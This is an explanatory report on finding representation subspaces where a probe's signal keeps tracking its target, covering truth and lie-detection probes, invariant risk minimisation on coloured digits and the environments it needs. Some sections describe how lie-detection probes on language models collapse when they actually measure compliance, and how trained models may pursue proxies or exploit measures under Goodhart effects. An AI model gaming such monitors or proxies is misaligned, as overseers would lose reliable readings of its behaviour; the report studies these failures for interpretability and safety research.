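# Subspaces in which a model's internal signal keeps tracking its target

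## What it means for an internal signal to track a target

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The list that a layer computes for an input is the network's *representation* of that input, or its activation. For example, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model with 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

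The people who build or supervise a model often hope to find something specific in those numbers: whether a statement is true, say, or whether an answer is any good. The thing they want to know is the *target variable*, written $Y$. A quantity that they compute from the representation to stand in for it is a *proxy signal*. The usual way to get one is to train a *probe*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a probe as a classifier that learns to distinguish the activations for positive and negative examples of a concept. The probe of Poulis and colleagues is typical. It subtracts the average representation $\mu$ from the representation $h$ and computes

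$$p(Y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, one per number in $h$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the representation, and the signal is how far $h$ lies along it.

A signal of this kind nearly always tracks its target on the kind of data that produced it. It may stop doing so on other data, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may only correlate with the target. Researchers would therefore like to find a small subspace of the representation in which the signal keeps tracking the target when conditions change. Several literatures share this goal, but no single method is established. Invariant learning looks for features whose relation to a label is the same in every dataset. Causal interpretability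 edits the internals of a trained network to locate the variables it computes with, sometimes using a learned search over subspaces (distributed alignment search). Causal representation learning studies which assumptions make it possible to recover hidden variables from data.

### Three conditions on a subspace

A representation $h$ of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A *subspace* is a flat slice of that space through the origin, described by $k$ basis vectors. *Projecting* a point onto the subspace keeps the part of it that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. For example, projecting a point in a room onto the floor keeps two of its coordinates and drops the height. If the basis vectors are perpendicular, have length one, and form the columns of a matrix $U$, the projector is $P = UU^\top$ and the projected representation is $Ph$. When $k = 1$, the subspace is a line,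 and the projection keeps only the position of $h$ along that line, which is what a linear probe reads.

This report looks at slices rather than individual numbers in the list because networks often spread one variable over many numbers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a finding about sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few learned directions. When researchers train several of them on the same model, the individual directions vary from run to run, but the subspaces those directions occupy are reproducible. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accordingly define a feature as a subspace and leave its meaning to further evidence. They add that a concept may need more than one dimension, in which case probes trained on different datasets can find different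 directions, each capturing part of the concept.

Let an *environment* $e$ be a setting with its own distribution of data, such as one dataset, one style of prompt or one deployment. The goal is then a projector $P$ onto a subspace with $k$ much smaller than $d$, such that:

1. *Prediction*: $Ph$ helps to predict $Y$.
2. *Invariance*: the distribution of the target given the projected representation, $p_e(Y \mid Ph)$, is the same in every environment $e$ under consideration.
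3. *Causation*: the link between $Ph$ and $Y$ is causal, and does not rest on some third thing that happened to vary along with $Y$.

An ordinary probe is trained only to predict $Y$, not to be invariant. Invariance alone, however, is not useful. If we project onto a direction of pure noise, the projection carries no information about $Y$, so the distribution of $Y$ given the projection is the same in every setting as long as the overall frequency of $Y$ does not change.

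Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, formalize invariance by splitting the whole space into an invariant subspace of dimension $k$ and a perpendicular spurious one. The distribution of $Y$ given the invariant part must be identical across environments, while the distribution of the spurious part given the invariant part must differ between at least two of them. For their statistical results, they also assume that $Y$ equals a weighted sum of the invariant coordinates plus noise, so that the features generate the target. This is reasonable for an image whose shapes determine its label, but it fits a language model reading a statement rather badly, because the statement is already true or false before the model represents it. The invariance condition is compatible with both cases because it concerns only conditional distributions, which is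 also why it cannot replace the causal condition.

### Two features and a change of sign

The smallest useful example has a representation of two numbers. Let $Y$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$h_1 = Y + n_1, \qquad h_2 = aY + n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variances 1 and 0.25. The coefficient $a$ belongs to the environment. It is 1 during training and $-1$ later.

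During training $h_2$ is the better reading of $Y$, because it has a quarter of the noise variance of $h_1$. The best predictor weights each reading by one over its noise variance, giving 1 for $h_1$ and 4 for $h_2$, and divides by the sum of those weights plus 1 for what is known about $Y$ beforehand. This predictor is $(h_1 + 4h_2)/6$, which equals $(5Y + n_1 + 4n_2)/6$ during training. The noise in the numerator has variance $1 + 16 \times 0.25 = 5$, so the predictor's correlation with $Y$ is $5/\sqrt{30}$, about 0.91. When $a$ becomes $-1$, the numerator becomes $-3Y + n_1 + 4n_2$ and the correlation falls to $-3/\sqrt{14}$, about $-0.80$.

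| Environment | Correlation with $Y$: $(h_1 + 4h_2)/6$ | $h_1$ alone | $h_2$ alone | Mean squared error of $(h_1 + 4h_2)/6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ (training) | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| $a = 0$ | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.83 |
| $a = -1$ (later) | −0.80 | 0.71 | −0.89 | 2.39 |

After the change, the trained predictor does much worse than always guessing zero, which would give an error of 1. The best predictor that uses only $h_1$ is $h_1/2$, which has an error of 0.5 in every row.

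The line along $h_1$ meets the invariance condition because, given $h_1$, the target has mean $h_1/2$ and variance 0.5 for every value of $a$. The line along $h_2$ fails because the target's mean given $h_2$ changes from $0.8\,h_2$ in training to $-0.8\,h_2$ afterwards. Checking the other angles algebraically shows that the line along $h_1$ is the only one-dimensional subspace that passes in both environments. Finding it requires data from both environments, since with only the training data there is nothing to compare and every subspace passes trivially.

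Using $h_1$ alone loses a fifth of the correlation available in training, and the combined predictor does better as long as $a$ exceeds about 0.31. An engineer with good reason to think that $a$ will stay above that value should keep $h_2$. The invariant subspace is useful when the engineer doesn't know how $a$ will change.

Sign flips this clean do occur in language models. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is complete reversal. Probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 1 on the plain statements and close to 0 on the negated ones. The researchers then measured one direction that separates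 true from false with a sign that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation, like $h_2$, and another that separates them with the same sign either way, like $h_1$. At layer 7 the negation-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, against about 0.1 for the general one. The two were level by layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more in deeper layers. A probe trained on plain statements at layer 7 would therefore be expected to rely mainly on the negation-dependent direction, which reverses on negated statements.

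von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, produced the flip on purpose. They asked Llama 3.3 70B simple sums along with a formatting instruction, for instance to answer in square brackets, and supplied answers in which the correct one broke the instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. Obedience and truth normally go together, and here they pulled apart. Nearly all the lie-detection probes from earlier work fell below chance, most of them to an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.17. The one exception was a probe that also ran backwards on other tests. So these probes had largely been measuring compliance.

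Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe, adding examples with an instruction to give the false answer, which in effect gave it a second environment. As expected from this training, it scored 1.0 on the compliance test. Its score of 0.976 on answers that followed an instruction to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, is more telling, because its training data included no such characters. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes was nearly perfect on all three tests for known correlates but scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers, so some further, unidentified correlate was affecting it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's models also struggle with less contrived changes, such as long contexts and conversations of several turns.

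### Response to the target and use by the model

The causal condition mixes two separate questions. The first is whether the signal *responds to the target*, that is, whether $Ph$ changes when an experimenter edits the input to change $Y$ and keeps everything else fixed. The second is whether the model *uses* the signal, that is, whether its output changes accordingly when an experimenter edits the representation to change $Ph$ directly.

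For example, a thermometer in the hall responds to the temperature of the house even if the boiler runs on a timer and doesn't use the reading. If the boiler is instead wired to a sensor above the oven, it uses a reading that has little to do with how warm the house is.

Probe accuracy doesn't settle either question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually detects word frequency, and adds that later layers may never use the property a probe decodes. Joshi and colleagues explain the problem using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Probing gives evidence of association, whereas response and use both concern interventions. They compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more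 than the method supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode from a network and what affects the network's answer. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and reads its answer off one extra summary token, to count black shapes. Then they copied the representations of single patches from one image's run into another's. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's representation didn't change the answer, so the model was no longer using that information. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly, but replacing a shape's representation in a one-shape image with that of the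 same shape in a two-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The middle-layer result is a little less clear than the last-layer one, since a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in some other form.

Similarly, a direction in a language model can track truth across many kinds of statement without pushing the model towards it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statement at once. This gave a general direction that classified them with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the kind. To test whether the model uses such directions, they added a multiple of each one inside Llama-8B and measured how strongly the model preferred right answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of statement widened the gap in log-probability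 between right and wrong answers, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suspect that they depend on the choice of test, since the questions were all factual but the general direction also reflects data on flattery.

The clearest cases of use without response come from sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives features in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words it is associated with. The output score measures how strongly amplifying the feature promotes those associated words. One late-layer feature had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Amplifying it made the model write about hair, but hair words did not activate it. An early-layer feature for the word "primary" had an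 input score of 0.82 and an output score near 0. Features rarely scored high on both. The hair feature presumably responds to something, perhaps to contexts in which hair is about to come up, but not to the variable that its effect on the output suggests.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two families of language model, the circuits that encode a concept do not causally overlap with the circuits that generate the output. If that holds widely, it is normal for these networks to contain signals that respond to a target but are not used. Neuroscientists have found such signals in human vision too. Hu and colleagues cite work in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Philosophers disagree about whether an unused signal counts as a representation.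 *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a signal must be used in a given task to count as one, and objects that tying the definition to particular tasks makes it not general enough.

Which property matters depends on the task. Monitoring a model from outside mainly requires a stable response, and Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may work for monitoring even if they are poor for steering. Changing behaviour by editing the representation requires that the model use the signal. Use also matters somewhat for monitoring, because if the model's output does not depend on a signal, further training can let the signal decay without hurting performance.

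A signal can also respond to its target without being invariant. In the two-feature example, suppose that $Y$ causes $h_2$. Then $h_2$ responds to the target in both environments, but in opposite directions. Now suppose instead that $h_2$ follows some other variable, such as compliance, which equals $Y$ in training and $-Y$ later. Then $h_2$ does not respond to $Y$ at all. The two cases produce the same data, and only an experiment that changes $Y$ while holding compliance fixed can distinguish them.

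### When someone optimises the signal

So far the environment has changed by itself. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, the designers often cause the change by taking a signal that tracks something good and training a model to raise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that measures tend to fail in this way once someone optimises for them. The paper distinguishes four forms. In the regressional form, selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal form, selection reaches unusual states where the old relation no longer holds. In the adversarial form, another agent with different goals exploits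 the measure. In the causal form, which bears most directly on subspaces, the optimiser's own action changes the causal path between goal and proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways an optimiser's action can break the relation between a metric and a goal. The optimiser may act on a shared cause of the two. For example, two school tests may correlate partly because some pupils are good at tests in general; once a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, one score predicts the other less well. The optimiser may act on an intermediate step between goal and metric, which raises the metric and can leave the goal unchanged. Or it may set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. In each case the action breaks a real relation, so the failure doesn't require a mistake about how the variables were related beforehand.

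In the two-feature example, an optimiser that can push $h_2$ up by 3 raises the trained predictor by 2 without changing $Y$. Projecting onto the invariant subspace, $h_1$, prevents this. It doesn't prevent the regressional form, because $h_1$ is still half noise, and among cases with $h_1 = 4$ the average $Y$ is only 2. If the optimiser can also act on $h_1$, pushing it up by 4 raises the predictor $h_1/2$ by 2, again without changing $Y$. Invariance across $a = 1$ and $a = -1$ doesn't protect against this, because neither environment includes tampering with $h_1$. Formal work such as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes regimes in which optimising a proxy stays useful, becomes useless or does harm.

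A proxy can also become the model's own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective. Training selects such a model only by its results on the *base objective*, the one its designers specified. The model is *proxy-aligned* if it pursues a stand-in that was correlated with the base objective during training. In the paper's causal graph, some variable $X$ raises both the internal and the base objective. $X$ can be the stand-in itself, as with a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, until the robot learns to scatter the dust and sweep again. $X$ can also be the base objective. For example, a robot whose objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner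 will clean floors until it finds the soil in a potted plant.

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such proxies: using one takes less computation than working out at every step what serves the base objective. This works only if the proxy has a "relatively stable causal relationship" with the base objective, and training can test that stability only in the situations it contains. Their argument is theoretical and their robots are hypothetical, but the structure is the same as in the two-feature example. In another of their cases, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there, just as $a = 1$ makes $h_2$ look like a good reading of $Y$. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The agent certainly uses its signal for redness, but whether that signal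 tracks doors depends on the mazes.

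## Learning to ignore colour: invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits

By 2019 there were methods for finding stable predictors among named variables, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. One of them, invariant causal prediction, searches for a set of variables whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. This doesn't help with images, because their variables are pixels and no single pixel has a fixed meaning, so a network has to construct the stable variables itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training objective for this, and much of the later work on invariant representations in neural networks starts from it.

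Their motivating example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the network classifies the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of one country's cow photographs show grass and 90% of another's do, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass isn't fixed. Researchers usually lose this information by pooling and shuffling their data before training, so Arjovsky and colleagues keep data from different environments, such as the two countries, separate.

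### The task

To test the idea, they built a task with a known spurious feature, colour. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

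Because of the label noise, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, like $h_2$ in the two-feature example. A method that minimises the error in the worst training environment, instead of the average error, would therefore still choose colour.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
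| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

Standard training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data, did far worse than guessing once the colours reversed. Its training accuracy was a little above the 85% that colour alone gives on average, so the network had probably also memorised some training images. The invariant method lost only four points between training and test, which suggests that it still relied slightly on colour. Its test accuracy was six points below that of the network that saw only grey images.

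The comparison also somewhat favours the method. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experimenters chose the invariant network's settings using its results on all three environments, including the test one, but chose the standard network's settings arbitrarily.

### One classifier for every environment

The method divides the network in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the image into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ be the average loss of the combination in environment $e$. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is the problem

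$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

This has two levels. The inner level holds $\Phi$ fixed and finds the best classifier for each environment separately. A representation passes only if a single $w$ is best in every environment. The outer level picks the passing representation with the lowest total loss. Without the outer level, a constant representation could be selected, since it can pass even though it discards all information about the input.

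In the coloured digits example, the two classes and the two colours are coded as $-1$ and $1$. With squared error, the best prediction from colour is 0.8 times the colour in one training environment and 0.6 times in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. The best prediction from the digit is 0.5 times the digit's class in both environments, so a representation that keeps the digit and drops the colour meets the requirement that one classifier be best in both.

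IRM's notion of invariance is weaker than the earlier condition on $p_e(Y \mid Ph)$, which requires the whole distribution to match across environments. For the usual losses, IRM requires only that the *average* of the target given the representation be the same in every environment. In the two-feature example, the best weight on $h_2$ alone is $a/(a^2 + 0.25)$, which is 0.8 both when $a = 1$ and when $a = 0.25$. With those two training environments, $h_2$ satisfies IRM's condition, although the variance of $Y$ around the prediction is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Its total error is 1, the same as that of $h_1$, so the two score equally on the objective. If $a$ later becomes $-1$, the error of $0.8\,h_2$ is 3.4. Adding a third training environment with $a = 0.5$ would make $h_2$ fail the condition, because the best weight there is 1.

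### From two levels to a penalty

Solving the problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment again each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty based on the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ in each environment, which is zero when $w$ is best and changes smoothly. A more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment, jumps at the point where colour disappears. This is because when $\Phi$ shrinks the colour feature almost to nothing, the best classifier multiplies it by a huge number to compensate.

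They then fixed $w$, since $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling of it. In the practical version, called IRMv1, $\Phi$ outputs a single score, $w$ is the number 1, and training minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The penalty measures whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{score} - Y)^2$, the derivative with respect to the scale is the average of $(\text{score} - Y) \times \text{score}$. If the score is 0.7 times the colour, a compromise between 0.8 and 0.6, the derivative is $-0.07$ in the environment where the scores are too small and $0.07$ in the one where they are too large. If the score is 0.5 times the digit's class, the derivative is zero in both. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted.

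The penalty covers only rescaling of the classifier, so a score that isn't invariant can pass if its errors cancel on average. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that their restriction to linear classifiers could let such predictors through, and left open whether the ordinary loss term would rule them all out. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

The penalty also constrains $v$ only weakly in high dimensions. For a linear score $v \cdot h$, each environment adds one equation, $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. A Llama-3.1-8B layer has 4,096 dimensions, so two environments give two equations in 4,096 unknowns. A very large family of directions satisfies both, and the training loss determines which of them is learned.

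### More spurious dimensions than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments even the exact method needs. In their model, the label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with the same mean and variance in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The network's input is a mixture of all these features. If the mixture is linear and there are $E$ environments, IRM recovers the invariant predictor when $E > d_e$. Otherwise, its best solution relies on spurious features.

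The proof comes down to counting equations. A spurious direction $p$ escapes detection if the best classifier on $p \cdot z_e$ is the same everywhere. For a unit-length $p$, the best weight is twice the mean divided by the variance, so $p$ must satisfy

$$p \cdot \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for the same constant } c \text{ in all } E \text{ environments.}$$

These are $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. They have a solution when $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent (the length of $p$ only changes $c$). The resulting feature still predicts the label in training, so including it lowers the loss and improves the objective value.

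The method may do well on the coloured digits because colour is roughly one spurious dimension and the dataset supplies two environments. A representation of text could have a hundred spurious dimensions, and under this model the method would then need more than a hundred suitably varied environments. More data from the same few environments wouldn't help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data in each. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for the linear case in which the required number of environments grows with the dimension, but they called it pessimistic because two were enough in their experiments.

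For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features in regions around the training data and all the features everywhere else. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, and its penalty shrinks exponentially with $d_e$. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor produced by standard training, and if the correlations have reversed there, it is wrong almost every time. This existence proof shows that the objective can't exclude such a network, but gradient descent might never find one.

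### A penalty that favours colour

Kamath and colleagues found a failure of penalised IRM that adding more environments of the same kind doesn't fix. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, the digit's class and the colour, and changed the noise. The digit now agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. This makes the digit the stronger guide, so the task should be easier. The exact version of IRM predicts 0.8 times the digit's class. The penalised version, with $\lambda$ taken to infinity, gives a score with the digit's sign, but the score's size still depends on colour. It is 0.956 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.294 when it doesn't.

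This score passes because its errors cancel. In the first training environment the correct sizes are 0.946 and 0.385, so the score is slightly too large in the common case and much too small in the rarer one. Rescaling all the scores together does not improve them. The errors also cancel in the other environment, and for any rate of agreement between colour and label.

When the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the penalised version, IRMv1, has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for standard training and 0.18 for exact IRM. Adding any number of training environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time has no effect. Raising $\lambda$, which is supposed to enforce more invariance, increases the reliance on colour. The effect was milder in real networks trained on this variant. IRMv1 did about as badly as standard training, and the gap between them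 became clearer only when the architecture processed colour separately from shape.

Kamath and colleagues also imitated sampling noise by shifting the agreement rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. With these shifts, no useful score satisfied the condition exactly, and the version with infinite $\lambda$ gave every input a score of zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose one.

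### Choosing the settings

The choice of settings mattered a great deal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper with two others, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They gave every method the same amount of tuning, used three rules for selecting the settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Coloured digits: standard (%) | Coloured digits: IRM (%) | All seven datasets: standard (%) | All seven datasets: IRM (%) |
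|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| The test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The figures for coloured digits average over three runs of the task, each tested on a different environment, so they aren't comparable with the original figures. IRM's lead of nearly 12 points appears only when the experimenter selects settings using labels from the test environment, which a real user wouldn't have. Selecting by accuracy in the training environments tends to favour networks that rely on colour, because colour makes them more accurate there.

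Averaged across all seven datasets, no method beat standard training by more than one point under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to larger networks, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and careful tuning. But the result is weaker evidence against IRM than it looks because, as they note, changing the environment in the datasets other than coloured digits alters the appearance of the images but probably not the relation between image and label. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite a later argument that many benchmarks favour standard training because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact.

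### Work of 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have shown more clearly when IRM helps. In the one closest to a probe on a language model, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze a small text encoder, DistilBERT, and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it computes for each text. The classifier had to judge whether a book review was helpful, sort news by topic or tell thrillers from romances by their plots. They introduced shortcuts by inserting a word determined by the label, by having a hidden common cause influence both the label and the shortcut, or by keeping a biased selection of examples. The strength of the shortcut differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test.

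IRM beat standard training in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On familiar data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. The conditions favoured IRM because the experimenters designed the environments around one known shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that earlier work on language found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built them to vary a known bias. In their own tests with actors' names, which carry real information about a film, they had to adjust the strength of the penalty carefully.

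Other results are less encouraging, even on the original task. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimates the worst error rate a classifier could have if the colouring changed. It is about 0.95 for standard training, 0.90 for a method that minimises the loss of the worst group, and 0.65 for IRM, all worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* tests a milder version of the task, on which IRM beat standard training by 3 points with 500 training images and by 1 point with 2,000.

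Some newer methods aim to generalise to new conditions in other ways. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) does this by deceiving detectors of distribution shift. *GRIT* (2025) uses a limited number of noisy invariant pairs, in which two examples share the features that matter and differ in others. On the coloured digits, a pair could show the same digit in both colours. This would isolate colour directly, whereas IRM has to infer colour's role from a difference in correlations.

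### The case for keeping unstable features

An unstable feature is often worth keeping, although everything above assumes it should be removed. In the coloured digits' test environment, colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy if the predictions are reversed, while the digit predicts it with 75%. An observer could even detect the reversal without labels, because colour matches the digit's class in 70% of images when it agrees with the label 90% of the time, and in only 30% of images when it agrees 10% of the time. Zuo and Wang describe an earlier method by Eastwood and colleagues that uses this kind of information. It assigns provisional labels in a new environment from the stable features, then uses those labels to relearn how to predict from the unstable ones.

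Zuo and Wang give a more general reason to keep such features, which is that some causes of the target may be unobserved. In their running example, the target $Y$ is the sum of two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, plus noise, and $X$ is $C_1 - C_2$ plus separate noise. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. Only $C_2$ and $X$ are available to the predictor. $X$ doesn't cause $Y$, but it carries information about the unobserved cause $C_1$. A predictor that uses only $C_2$ has a mean squared error of 2. Adding $X$ gives the predictor $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$, which lowers the error to 1.5.

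Whether including $X$ still lowers the error depends on what changes. If the mean of $C_1$ moves by 2, the error of the causal predictor, supposedly the safe one, rises to 6, while that of the predictor with $X$ rises only to 2.5. If instead $X$ gains extra noise with a standard deviation of 2, the causal predictor's error stays at 2 and the other's again rises to 2.5.

Their method therefore learns when to use $X$. Extra noise in $X$ raises its variance and weakens its correlation with $C_2$, and both changes can be measured without labels. The method uses many training environments to learn a rule that maps such statistics to a choice of features. It improved prediction in simulations and two applications, though the gains on census income data were small. The training environments must include some in which $X$ becomes unreliable, and no rule of this kind can distinguish two shifts that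 look the same in the unlabelled data but call for different features.

This is a good argument against discarding unstable features by default in ordinary prediction. It is less persuasive when a model has an incentive to manipulate the feature, because the manipulation may not resemble any shift across the training environments.

### Stability without intervention

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan had earlier proposed a different standard for a good representation, that a feature should be a necessary and sufficient cause of the label. They measure this by the probability that the label would take its observed value if someone set the feature to its observed value, and would not if someone set the feature to anything else. Because this probability concerns interventions, they have to assume that the data reveal enough about any hidden common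 causes to estimate it from a single dataset.

IRM needs no such assumption about hidden causes, but it tests only whether one classifier fits all the datasets supplied. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors. If colour had agreed with the label in 85% of images in both training environments, it would have passed IRM's test, and the classifier would have relied on it because it predicted the label better than digit shape did.

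No one intervenes on the network either. In the original experiment, the network uses its score because the score is its output. But a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, like that of Grunenwald and colleagues, can be perfectly stable while a model built on the same encoder ignores the direction the classifier uses.

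## How much data and computation it takes to recover an invariant subspace

The count of environments in the previous section assumed unlimited data in each one and ignored search time. Real datasets are finite, and an exhaustive search through the directions of a 4,096-dimensional layer would never finish. Zhou and colleagues study both limits in a linear-Gaussian model, where one can work out which resource runs short first. For a representation as large as a language model's, different environments usually run short first.

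### Environments that vary too little

Recall that the model splits the $d$ dimensions of the representation into a $k$-dimensional invariant subspace, here called $V_{\text{inv}}$, and a perpendicular spurious one. Let $X_{\text{inv}}$ and $X_{\text{sp}}$ be the parts of the representation that lie in each. In the version with the most explicit results, the invariant part has the same Gaussian distribution in every environment and

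$$Y = w \cdot X_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon, \qquad X_{\text{sp}} = \mu_e Y + \eta.$$

Here $w$ is a fixed unit vector, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are noise. Only $\mu_e$ depends on the environment. It has one entry per spurious coordinate, which sets how strongly the coordinate follows the target in that environment.

Zhou and colleagues measure the distance between an estimate $\hat V$ and the true subspace by subtracting the projector onto one from the projector onto the other, squaring the entries of the difference, summing them and taking the square root. For two lines at an angle $\varphi$, the squared distance is $2\sin^2\varphi$, so it ranges from 0 to 2. For two $k$-dimensional subspaces, it can reach $2k$.

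The *separation* $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ. With the invariant part held fixed, each spurious coordinate has an average in each environment, and these averages span a range across environments. $\gamma$ is the largest such range over the coordinates, with each range taken as a root mean square over values of the invariant part. In the model above, it equals the largest change in any single entry of $\mu_e$ between environments. In the two-feature example, $\gamma$ is about 1.41 when $a$ is 1 and $-1$ in the two environments, and 0.35 when $a$ is 1 and 0.5.

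If $\mu_e$ is the same in every environment, then $\gamma = 0$ and all the environments have the same distribution. Every subspace then passes the invariance test, even with unlimited data.

A large $\gamma$ isn't enough either. Suppose there are two spurious coordinates, with $\mu_1 = (1, 1)$ in one environment and $\mu_2 = (-1, 1)$ in the other. Then $\gamma = 2$, but only because of the first coordinate. The second has the same relation to $Y$ in both environments, so it passes as invariant, and a predictor that relies on it will fail if that relation later reverses. To catch this, Zhou and colleagues use the *environment-difference matrix*

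$$F = \sum_{e < e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top.$$

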